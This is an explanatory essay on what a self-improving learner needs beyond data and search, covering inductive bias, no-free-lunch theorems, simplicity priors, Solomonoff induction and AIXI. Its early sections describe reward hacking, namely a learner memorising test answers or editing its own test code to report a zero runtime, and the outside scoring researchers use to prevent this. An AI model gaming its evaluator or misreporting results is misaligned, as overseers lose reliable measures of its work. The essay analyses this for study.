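# What a general self-improving learner needs besides data and search: inductive bias, representation and evaluation

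## The unrestricted learner and its parts

A self-improving learner is a computer program that gets better at some task through experience and can also change how it learns. The idea is as old as the field of artificial intelligence. Some have long claimed that such a program would improve rapidly, perhaps without end, if it had ample data, could search freely among possible programs, and could modify its own code. A program that meets all three conditions is an *unrestricted learner*. Nobody has built one, but engineers now give real systems each of these freedoms to a limited degree, and it is far from obvious what a program that had them all in full would still lack.

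The claim combines two separate questions, whether the improvement has a ceiling that the program cannot pass however long it runs, and how fast the improvement goes. An analogy from Turing (1950) helps to separate them. A neutron that enters an atomic pile of less than critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds were like the small pile, because an idea put into them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", like the large pile.

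A learner could improve without limit but very slowly, or it could quickly reach a ceiling and stay there. As a made-up example, if each idea leads on average to r further ideas, the average total, counting the first idea, is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. At r = 0.9, the total is ten ideas. At r = 1.01, there is no ceiling, but the number of new ideas per round takes about seventy rounds to double.

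### Propose, score, keep or discard

In the basic loop, the system proposes a candidate, scores it, keeps it if the score improves, discards it if not, and repeats. Karpathy (2026) published a minimal version, *autoresearch*, in which an AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop with tools) edits the one file of code that trains a small language model. After each edit, the training runs for five minutes, and the agent keeps the edit only if the new model predicts held-out text better than the old one. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The agent may not edit the file that does the scoring.

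*Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026) applies such a loop to a model that picks out solar panels in images. The loop keeps a proposed edit Δ to the current training program c if m(c + Δ) > m(c), where m is the measured score, and otherwise goes back to c. It also rejects edits whose runs crash. Under this rule the measured score can never fall, but the loop discards any edit that lowers it now, even one that would have made a much better program reachable two edits later.

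Suppose a program must learn to sort lists of numbers faster. It starts with insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and slides each into its place among those before it. On a list of 1,000 items, this needs about 250,000 comparisons on average. Merge sort, which halves the list, sorts the halves and merges them, needs fewer than 10,000. The learner has a hundred test lists and the loop, but no knowledge of merge sort.

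Every sorting program the learner might adopt is a *hypothesis*. If none of the hundred lists contains the same number twice, a program that sorts any list and one that drops repeated numbers can both pass every test, and the results don't distinguish them. Whatever makes the learner choose one over the other is its *inductive bias*. It might prefer the shorter program, or the one it found first. An inductive bias written down as probabilities over hypotheses, before any data come in, is a *prior*.

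The *representation* is the language in which the learner writes its candidate programs, and it determines which programs are short and which are close together. Merge sort takes about a dozen lines in a language that lets a program call itself, and is longer and clumsier in one that doesn't. A one-line edit can't turn insertion sort into merge sort in either language, so a learner that changes one line at a time has to go through intermediate programs to get from one to the other.

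The *proposer* generates candidates. It could be a routine that shuffles lines at random, or a language model trained on every algorithms textbook. The share of its candidates that are useful is its *hit rate*, which strongly affects how quickly the learner improves. If each test takes a second, an improvement comes about every three hours when one edit in 10,000 helps, and about every ten seconds when one in ten does.

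Another part is the *evaluator*. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word for anything that maps a candidate to a signal of quality, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a learned model of human preferences or a human rater. For the sorting program, the *true objective* is speed and correctness on whatever lists people give it. The evaluator returns a *proxy score*, here the average time on a hundred particular lists. A program that stores the sorted answers to those hundred lists and prints them on request would score very well but could not sort any other list. This is *reward hacking*, which raises the proxy score without advancing the true objective.

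A learner that can edit its own test code has an even easier trick, which is to report a running time of zero. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents build on the results of earlier trials to write better training code. The researchers measure every score outside the code that the agents may edit, to stop them from printing a better score or a fake runtime. An unrestricted learner, by definition, has no such protection. Improvement is judged by an evaluator, so a learner that can rewrite its evaluator can change what counts as improvement. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, which uses a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind. Their sample is rough, since most of it was sorted by keyword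 rules on titles and abstracts, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

So far the learner has changed only the sorter. *Self-modification* is a change to the learner itself: its code, weights, architecture, learning rule or rule for accepting changes. The sorting learner might find that edits to the innermost loop improve the sorter more often than other edits, and rewrite its proposer to try those first. *Recursive self-improvement* occurs when such a change makes the learner better at finding the next improvement, and that improvement makes it better at finding the one after.

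A better product can feed back into the learner, but the effect is often weak. Suppose the learner spends a tenth of its time ranking candidates with its own sorter. Even a sorter that took no time would speed up the whole loop by only 11 percent. Getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving, and researchers mostly measure task performance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 ran the old and new procedures from the same starting point on the same budget. Without that comparison, a later procedure may look good only because it began with a better system.

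### Turing, Dartmouth and Good

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he estimated, sixty people might program an adult mind by hand in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and educating it. He hoped the child brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He was betting that a learner can do without much built-in bias.

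Turing did not expect to get the child machine right the first time. He proposed building a machine, teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. This is the propose-score-keep loop with a person in two of its roles. Turing thought the person would make it faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it, giving the proposed changes a high hit rate.

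Two of Turing's remarks apply to the unrestricted learner. The first is that the information a pupil receives through reward and punishment alone cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A night of a hundred keep-or-discard verdicts supplies at most a hundred bits, so a learner that makes progress in one night must be drawing on something else, such as detailed error logs or what its proposer knew beforehand. The second addresses the apparent paradox that a machine's rules can change even though they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. Turing answered that learning changes only rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", and compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. This implies that something underlying those rules stays fixed, and it is unclear what that would be in the unrestricted learner.

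A year later, in 1951, he was less guarded and expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject).

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men and listed self-improvement fifth among seven research topics. They gave it three sentences, suggesting that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some schemes for this existed, and that the question could perhaps be studied in the abstract. Two of the other topics had more substance. Under item four, they noted that a machine that can check answers mechanically can solve a problem by trying every possible answer in order, but that this is inefficient, so a theory is needed of how much calculation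 a problem takes. Under item seven, they guessed that creative thinking needs some randomness, guided by intuition. The proposal therefore included both a way to evaluate answers and a way to propose them, but nobody had yet connected these to self-improvement.

The argument that most people now have in mind comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Good expected these machines to be built from vast artificial neural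 circuitry and to design all later machines.

The first step is fairly solid. If people can build a machine at some level, a better designer than people can plausibly build one above it. But an explosion requires the step to repeat without the gains shrinking. Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on can continue forever without adding up to more than 20. Good's premises do not rule this out, and they include nothing about rates. He also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

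### Hall's case for and against a ceiling

In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked what half a century of attempts had shown. He called the property in dispute *universality*, a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He distinguished it from both human-level intelligence and speed. People might build a machine as clever as a person, and that machine might build another, without either being able to go further. He estimated from Moore's law that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but its capability might still have the same limit.

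The argument against universality was called the *bootstrap fallacy*. It held that the idea of an unboundedly self-improving machine is mistaken, because every attempt to build one has stalled at a disappointingly low level. Hall accepted that this record of failure was real. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their designers had marked out, and general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's AM and EURISKO came closest, but they stalled after a promising start. Automatic programming, the most direct way for a program to gain new abilities, had withered as a field. Animals show similar limits. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and humans also go through phases of fast learning and then level off.

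The preceding argument generalizes from failures, but the argument from inductive bias also applies to learners nobody has built yet. Any learner needs a bias, and faster, more effective learning requires a stronger one. But a strong bias restricts what the program can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck at a local maximum, a point from which every small change makes things worse. Any usable learner is therefore limited, and a universal learner is impossible.

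On the other side Hall collected six arguments of very uneven weight. The observation that many people feel no limit to what they could learn is weak, as he half admits. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that provably finds any regularity in a string of symbols, is stronger, but no computer can carry it out. Hall took from it only that nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations, which rules out a proof that learning must stop at some fixed level. His argument from evolution is the more interesting one. Evolution searches, builds a structure, and then faces a larger space of possibilities because of what it has built. By the logic that sank AM it should have stalled at single-celled life. It did not, so some technique must keep narrowing the search as complexity grows, and software might borrow it. (That technique, whatever it is, took a few billion years, so the case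 says nothing for speed.)

Hall found the case of the scientific community "the most compelling". A single scientist has a slow memory, grows old and dies, but science has none of these limits and does not appear to have an upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. At any time, prevailing ideas narrow what people can see, just as an individual's ideas do, but over centuries science has repeatedly replaced those ideas and reached concepts quite foreign to the world in which human brains evolved. Anyone who can build one human-level machine can build a community of them. Hall therefore concluded that universality is possible and that those who disagreed had mostly generalized from brains and programs below the threshold.

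His reply to the record of failure is logically fair, but it would excuse any number of further failures. The positive argument is an extrapolation from a few centuries of science without a visible ceiling, which are good evidence that any ceiling is high. Science also has an advantage over the unrestricted learner. Scientists have improved their instruments, methods and stock of knowledge while their brains have stayed much the same, and much of the scoring comes from experiments on the world, whose results no scientist can rewrite from the inside.

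Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than people imagined, because the feedback needs a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists. He also called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of AI and predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But Chen and colleagues, in their survey, repeat a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude was writing over 80 percent of the company's merged code by May 2026. According to the same report, people were still choosing which problems matter, which is closer to what Hall meant by a research scientist's work. He may therefore still be right that takeoff requires machines at that level, even though he was wrong about the order in which AI would reach different professions.

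Hall's answer to the argument from bias is the least settled part of his account. He wrote that individuals often have the wrong bias and never gain the insight they need, but that a community can search the space of possible biases until one matches the structure of some part of reality. This loosens the trade-off between speed and generality, since no single member has to be general, but it does not remove bias. The community has to try some biases before others, and that order is itself a bias. It also needs some way to tell when a bias fits, and the obvious candidate is more data.

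## Why data alone do not determine predictions

More data can show that a learner's inductive bias is bad, but no amount of data can replace having one. Readers can check this by hand on a problem with only three yes-or-no inputs.

Three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, can each be on or off. Each case is written as three digits, so 110 means x1 and x2 are on and x3 is off. There are eight cases. A *Boolean function* labels each case positive or negative, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. If a teacher tells the learner that 111 and 110 are positive and that 011 and 100 are negative, those labels rule out 240 functions. The remaining 16 agree on the four labeled cases and cover every possible way to label the other four (000, 001, 010 and 101). For each unseen case, eight of the 16 functions give a positive label and eight give a negative one.

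A fifth label cuts the sixteen remaining functions to eight, which again split evenly on each of the three unseen cases. After seven labels, two functions are left, and they disagree about the last case. A learner that treats all 256 functions alike can repeat the labels it has received but has no basis for predicting a new one. With three inputs, it could wait until it had seen all eight cases, but a hundred inputs give about 10³⁰ cases, too many for even an unrestricted learner with free access to data to see.

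A learner restricted to conjunctions, which are rules that require certain inputs to be on or off and ignore the rest, has 27 rules to choose from. Since 111 and 110 are both positive, the rule can't mention x3 and can't require x1 or x2 to be off. That leaves "x1 and x2", "x1", "x2", and the empty rule that labels everything positive. The negative label on 011 eliminates "x2" and the empty rule, and the one on 100 eliminates "x1". Only "x1 and x2" remains, and it labels all four unseen cases negative.

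Tom Mitchell gave the general argument in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. If a learner allows every possible labeling and requires only that a hypothesis fit the examples, the remaining hypotheses split evenly on every new case. It can generalize only if something besides the examples makes it prefer some hypotheses to others. The conjunction learner could make its prediction because it excluded 229 functions from the start.

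Restricting the learner to a different set of rules would have given a different prediction. Suppose the learner may use only parity rules, which check whether the number of "on" inputs in some chosen set is odd or even. There are 16 of these, and again exactly one fits the four labels. It requires an even number of x1 and x2 to be on, which means that x1 equals x2.

| Case | Label | "x1 and x2" | "x1 equals x2" |
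|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | positive | positive | positive |
| 110 | positive | positive | positive |
| 011 | negative | negative | negative |
| 100 | negative | negative | negative |
| 000 | unseen | negative | positive |
| 001 | unseen | negative | positive |
| 010 | unseen | negative | negative |
| 101 | unseen | negative | negative |

Both learners fit the data perfectly, each has a single hypothesis left, and they contradict each other on half of the unseen cases.

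If the teacher now labels 000 positive, no conjunction fits the examples any more, and the conjunction learner has no hypothesis left. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, called this a fundamental difficulty of the learning programs of their day, which could never learn a concept that their fixed language could not express. They proposed a program that extends its own language, using several sources of knowledge to recommend plausible extensions. Because a language can be extended in a great many ways, those recommendations are also a bias. A milder option is to allow all 256 functions and rank them, so that the learner drops a higher-ranked function only when an example contradicts it. Some function will then fit any consistent set of examples, but somebody still has to supply the ranking.

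### The no-free-lunch theorems

Mitchell's argument leaves open whether some ways of generalizing are better than others on average. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved that none is if every target function is equally likely. In that case, all learning algorithms have the same expected *off-training-set error*, the error rate on cases outside the training data. With two labels, it is one half. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error on as many target functions as B does.

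The Boolean example contains most of the proof. After seeing the four labels, a learner predicts the labels of the four unseen cases. Of the sixteen targets still possible, one matches all four predictions, four differ from the predictions in one case, six in two, four in three, and one in all four. These counts are the same whatever the learner predicts, so it averages two mistakes across the sixteen targets. The same is true for every other way of labeling the training cases, so the average is also two across all 256 targets.

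The result depends on how one counts mistakes. It holds when a prediction is simply right or wrong, but Wolpert noted in a working paper that algorithms do differ a priori under squared error. If labels are random zeros and ones, for instance, a firm guess costs 0.5 on average, while a forecast of one half costs only 0.25. (That is a reward for admitting ignorance, and no use to anyone who needs the label.)

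Leaving out the cases already seen when measuring error is a more contested choice, because most learning theory counts them. Counting them gives a learner that remembers its examples an advantage over one that forgets them, but a limit remains. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David in which a learner sees at most half of all possible cases. For every algorithm, some target exists on which its expected error over all cases is at least a quarter, although another algorithm makes no mistakes on that target. The quarter comes from guessing wrong half the time on the unseen half. Because this is an average over all targets, at least one target must have an error that high, so the result does not depend on any assumption about which targets are likely.

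Wolpert's example was *cross-validation*, the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. It holds back part of the data, trains each algorithm on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. The two methods do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged uniformly over targets. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert restated this with two scientists who have the same favorite algorithms, but one chooses among them by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Each scientist's method of choosing, combined with the fixed list of algorithms, is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem would also apply to a program that tests its own learning rules and keeps the best.

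The same work starts from a formula for the expected error given data d, which is the sum of L(h, f) · P(h | d) · P(f | d) over all hypotheses h and targets f. L(h, f) is the error of h when f is the truth, P(h | d) is the chance that the learner settles on h, and P(f | d) is the chance that f is the truth. A learner does well to the extent that its distribution over hypotheses aligns with the true distribution over targets. If all targets that fit the data are equally likely, summing over f gives every h the same off-training-set error, so the learner's choice of h doesn't matter.

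Wolpert and William Macready published a companion theorem for optimization in 1997. It covers algorithms that try candidates one at a time, see the score of each, never repeat a candidate, and are judged only by the scores they find. Averaged uniformly over all possible ways to assign scores to candidates, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. For example, with three candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible score tables. An algorithm that tries the candidates in order produces each of the eight possible score sequences once across these tables, and so does one that starts with the third candidate and uses its score to choose the next.

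The no-free-lunch theorem holds because, if every assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely, the score of an untried candidate is independent of every score so far. A program that differed from merge sort by one comment would then be no more likely to sort quickly than a page of random characters. Researchers later showed that the theorem holds under a weaker condition, namely if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates leaves the probability of each assignment unchanged.

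### Do real problems look like the average?

Critics have mostly objected to the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with those who say it amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a run of one million 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, the next item is still as likely to be 0 as 1.

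They reply that real data look nothing like a uniform draw, because real data can be compressed. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in some fixed language that outputs it. Few strings can have a short program, because there are few short programs and each outputs at most one string. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of n-bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than the string. For k = 10, that is at most one string in 512.

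Nobody can compute K exactly, but the size of any compressed file plus the program that unpacks it is an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues used the compression tool bzip2 to reduce a dataset of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB. After they shuffled the data, bzip2 reduced it only to 836.7 MB, so most of the saving came from the order of the text and not from a wasteful file format. The difference was smaller for LibriSpeech, a set of audio recordings, which compressed to 8.36 GB before shuffling and 9.69 GB after. The probability that data drawn uniformly at random would compress as well as the reviews did is less than 1 in 10^(1.29 billion).

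They then proved a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, about nearly every random dataset instead of an average over targets. Suppose n cases receive labels drawn uniformly at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

CE(p) is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that p assigns to the correct label. Lower is better, and uniform guessing scores ln C. K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier p, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

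The proof turns a classifier into a compression scheme. A classifier that gives the correct labels high probability can encode them in few bits, about n · CE(p) / ln 2. Those bits, together with the bits that describe the classifier, form a complete description of the labels. But there are Cⁿ ways to label the data and far fewer short descriptions, so random labels almost always need close to n log₂ C bits. On random labels, the number of bits a classifier saves compared with guessing is therefore almost never much larger than the number needed to describe the classifier.

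With 50,000 cases, two classes, δ = 0.05 and a classifier of 1,000 bits, the cross-entropy on random labels can't fall below about 0.679 (leaving out c), against 0.693 for guessing. Random labels contain no pattern, so to fit them well the classifier would need about one bit per label, which means storing them. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one applies to the cases used to fit the classifier.

### What a short hypothesis guarantees

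The same counting gives a positive result. For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the probability that its error on n independent examples understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). A learner chooses among many hypotheses after seeing the data, so these probabilities add up. One can ration them by allowing each hypothesis a share 2^(−K) of the total failure probability δ, where K is the length of its program. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^(−K) and solving for ε gives the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every hypothesis at once,

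true error − training error ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.08 for a hypothesis of 1,000 bits and about 0.83 for one of 100,000 bits. The second bound is useless, since random guessing between two classes has an error of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.08 would take about five million examples. The bound is also useless for a network with a million weights stored at 32 bits each, unless someone finds a much shorter description of the network.

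The bound assumes that the examples come independently from the same source as the future cases, but not that the world is simple. It is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. There are fewer than 2^1001 programs of up to 1,000 bits but 2^50,000 ways to label 50,000 cases, so if the labels are random, there is almost never a short program with low training error, and the guarantee is true but useless. Wolpert also concluded that low training error, a large training set and small capacity (the number of different labelings that a family of hypotheses can fit) are not enough to infer that the error on unseen cases is probably small. For example, "x1 and x2" came from a small family and fitted every training label, yet it is wrong half the time across the sixteen remaining targets.

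### The tests on networks

The guarantee is useful only if real problems have short hypotheses that fit. Goldblum and colleagues trained small networks on tables of data with equally many examples of each class. To keep the description short, they trained only 250 to 2,000 numbers per network and then rounded them. For most of the tables, encoding the network and its corrections took well under the n log₂ C bits needed to list the labels directly. Image networks also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures, even when the total included about 2.5 KB for the code that defines the network and unpacks the labels.

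In another test, they took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a small vision network on the images. Such a network is biased toward patterns among neighboring pixels, which mean nothing in these images. The networks still generalized well, and the bound above accounted for most of their measured performance. This shows that a learner with an apparently wrong bias can also have a more general one that lets it generalize. The test doesn't show that a vision network is a good choice for airline data, because it didn't include methods designed for tables.

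The researchers measured that preference more directly in language models. They generated number sequences from small formulas built out of addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i, such as (2 + i) × i, which produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, than in the small ones.

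GPT-3 had already been trained on a large part of the internet. To test for a model's bias before any training, the researchers had GPT-2 models with random weights generate 100,000 strings of 100 binary symbols each. They measured each string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the string when repeated. Uniformly random strings had an average complexity of 98.36. Strings from the untrained models averaged between 97.99 and 98.00, depending on model size, and strings from the trained models averaged 60.81, 48.41 and 46.34, from the smallest model to the largest.

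Goldblum and colleagues conclude that even untrained language models prefer simplicity. The difference is less than half a percent. It is statistically beyond doubt, but a sample of 100,000 would make almost any difference significant. On strings of ten symbols, the untrained models did give much higher probability to the most repetitive ones, but at a hundred symbols, nearly all of the preference comes from training. The measure also counts only repetition as simplicity, and trained language models are known to repeat themselves too much.

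Goldblum and colleagues' last tests concern the choice of a learner, which people usually make by hand and an unrestricted learner would make for itself. They calculate that if one picks the best of 100 million models by their error on 20,000 held-back examples, the gap between the chosen model's measured error and its true error is less than 3.4 percentage points, with 99 percent probability. (The formula as they print it gives 2.4.) This bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so trying a vast number of biases takes surprisingly little data, at least if the list is fixed before anyone sees the scores.

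They also combined a small image network with a large one and penalized reliance on the large one. The small network alone correctly classified 93.8 percent of images in CIFAR-10 and 69.8 percent in the much larger ImageNet. The large network alone scored 72.0 and 81.1 percent, and the combination scored 93.9 and 81.1 percent. One flexible learner with a soft preference for simplicity therefore matched the better network on each of these datasets. On CIFAR-100, it scored about three points lower than the small network.

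### Simplicity is also a bias

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how far people can automate machine learning. They are largely right, because the theorems are often cited to show that each problem needs its own specially designed learner, and evidence from real data counts against this. But their learner succeeds because its bias suits many problems, and Mitchell argued only that a learner must have some bias.

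Whether a rule counts as simple depends on the vocabulary used to express it. *Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes the same eight cases of three Boolean inputs in two vocabularies. One uses x, y and z. The other uses a, b and c, where a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true, and b and c are similar combinations of two inputs. The rule "an odd number of x, y and z are true" needs a large decision tree in the first vocabulary but only a single letter in the second. Conversely, y is a single letter in the first but an odd-or-even rule over a, b and c in the second, so neither vocabulary is inherently simpler.

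In the example with the sixteen functions, "x1 and x2" and "x1 equals x2" are equally short in a language that has both "and" and "equals". If the language lacks one of these words, the rule that uses the other is shorter, and a learner that prefers short rules will choose it. The choice of language matters less for large datasets, because a program can define a missing word once and reuse it, but a self-improving learner often has to choose a rule after seeing only a handful of examples.

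The problem of induction also remains. Expecting the next dataset to be compressible because past ones were is itself a generalization from experience, which is the practice that needs justifying. Goldblum and colleagues concede that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world data will be like.

Wolpert argued that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the world is one where it beats guessing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert himself must justify the uniform average, or even the assumption that the universe draws learning problems from any distribution. Without that assumption, a weaker claim still holds, namely that every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well.

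Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that most standard learning methods, including cross-validation and Bayesian learning, need a *model* as well as data. The model is a set of hypotheses or a prior that the user supplies for the problem at hand. Learning theory can often prove that a method makes good use of whatever model it is given. Given a model, cross-validation is better justified than anti-cross-validation, even if the two perform equally well on a uniform average over all possible worlds. The user still has to defend the model, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this may lead to an endless regress, with each assumption resting on an earlier induction. But a specific assumption, such as one about airline delays, is much easier to examine than a general one about the uniformity of nature.

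This is a good account of what an engineer does, but an unrestricted learner has no engineer to supply the model. If it chooses its own models by some procedure, that procedure and the learning method together form an algorithm that takes only data, so the weaker claim applies to it. The claim also applies if the learner rewrites itself. Apart from chance, the starting program and the data determine every rewrite, and so every later prediction. The first version therefore already contains a bias about which rewrites to make in response to which data, even though later versions may look nothing like it. The theorems don't prevent such a learner from performing well in the actual world, because they guarantee only that it fails in some possible world.

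## The universal prior and the cost of full generality

A learner that fails in some possible worlds may still succeed in the real one. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a prediction method that keeps failing only on data that no computer program could have generated. This method, *Solomonoff induction*, is the strongest mathematical case for a fully general learner, but nobody can run it. Attempts to turn it into a working program show the drawbacks of full generality.

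### A vote among all programs

Suppose the data arrive as a string of zeros and ones and the task is to predict the next one. The method needs a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. It then has four steps:

1. Run every possible program on the machine.
2. Give each program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the probability of writing that program by flipping a coin ℓ times.
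3. Discard every program whose output does not begin with the data seen so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and of those that print 1. Each side's share of the total is the predicted probability.

As a made-up example, suppose only three programs fit the data. One has 10 bits and prints 0 next, and the other two have 12 bits each and print 1. The weights are 1/1024 for 0 and 2/4096 for 1, so 0 gets a probability of two thirds. If a 0 does come next, both 12-bit programs drop out. In symbols,

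M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

P(next bit is 1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. M is the *universal prior*.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the power of Solomonoff induction with a program that produces an endless stream of data, such as a fluid simulation. If the shortest version of that program has N bits, Solomonoff induction makes at most N wrong guesses, however long the stream runs. It guesses wrong only when programs holding at least half of the remaining weight predict the wrong bit. Those programs are then ruled out, so each error at least halves the total weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below 2^(−N), the weight of the true program, so there can be at most N errors. They can come at any time, though, so the learner can never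 be sure that it has made the last one.

If the source is noisy, wrong guesses never stop, but the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Let μ be the true source and K(μ) its Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that generates data with the right probabilities. Solomonoff's theorem is

Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁))² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

The inner sum runs over the possible next symbols a, and E averages over data from μ. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total squared error over an infinite stream is at most 693. Over the first million bits, the average error is therefore less than 0.0007 per bit.

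The proof relies on M including μ's own program with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which makes M(x) at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every string x. So ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2, however long x is. This logarithm is a sum with one term per prediction, and on average each term is at least the squared error of its prediction.

The same inequality holds for any computable predictor in place of μ. M's total loss in bits never exceeds such a predictor's by more than the length of that predictor's program. A learner that already predicted with M could therefore gain only a fixed number of bits by rewriting itself into another computable predictor, even over an endless stream. Unlike the bound for short hypotheses, the theorem doesn't require independent examples. It is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because M does not treat all targets as equally likely.

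But M is incomputable. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can identify the ones that run forever without printing anything. No other method can compute M's predictions either. If a program could, another program could use it to print the less likely bit at each step. M would then be wrong at every step on a sequence that a program generates, which contradicts the theorem. One can cap the length and running time of the programs and raise the caps step by step. The result approaches M, but nobody can compute how far from M it still is. Even with unlimited data and search, an unrestricted learner is still a program, so it can't carry out Solomonoff induction either.

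### The choice of machine

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine because program lengths do. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so if the translator takes 500 bits, switching machines raises K(μ) by at most 500 bits. That hardly matters over an endless stream, but over the first 500 bits of data, the priors of two machines can give opposite predictions, just as the conjunction and parity learners did on their eight cases.

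The choice matters far more when the learner acts. Marcus Hutter's *AIXI* is an idealized agent that extends Solomonoff induction to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent chooses actions and receives observations and rewards. AIXI considers every program q that reproduces its past observations and rewards, given its past actions. It then follows the plan π that maximizes

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, π)

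where R(q, π) is the total future reward if q is the true environment.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how a bad choice of universal machine can ruin this agent. They take any computable policy, however poor, and build an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows it but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They then construct a universal machine that gives this environment a very high weight. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an expected-reward threshold of 0.01, AIXI gives the environment a probability of about 99 percent. Following the policy never provides evidence against this environment, because the agent sees exactly what it would see if deviating had no penalty. AIXI therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so.

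If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI also predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than flipping a coin. Yet a passive predictor would lose almost nothing by using the same machine. Programs written for an ordinary machine need only about seven extra bits to run on it, and this overhead is what matters for prediction.

Leike and Hutter also describe a machine for agents that live for exactly m steps. Each of its programs begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all scrambles, actions make no difference to rewards, so every plan looks equally good. Their results also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence, which is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

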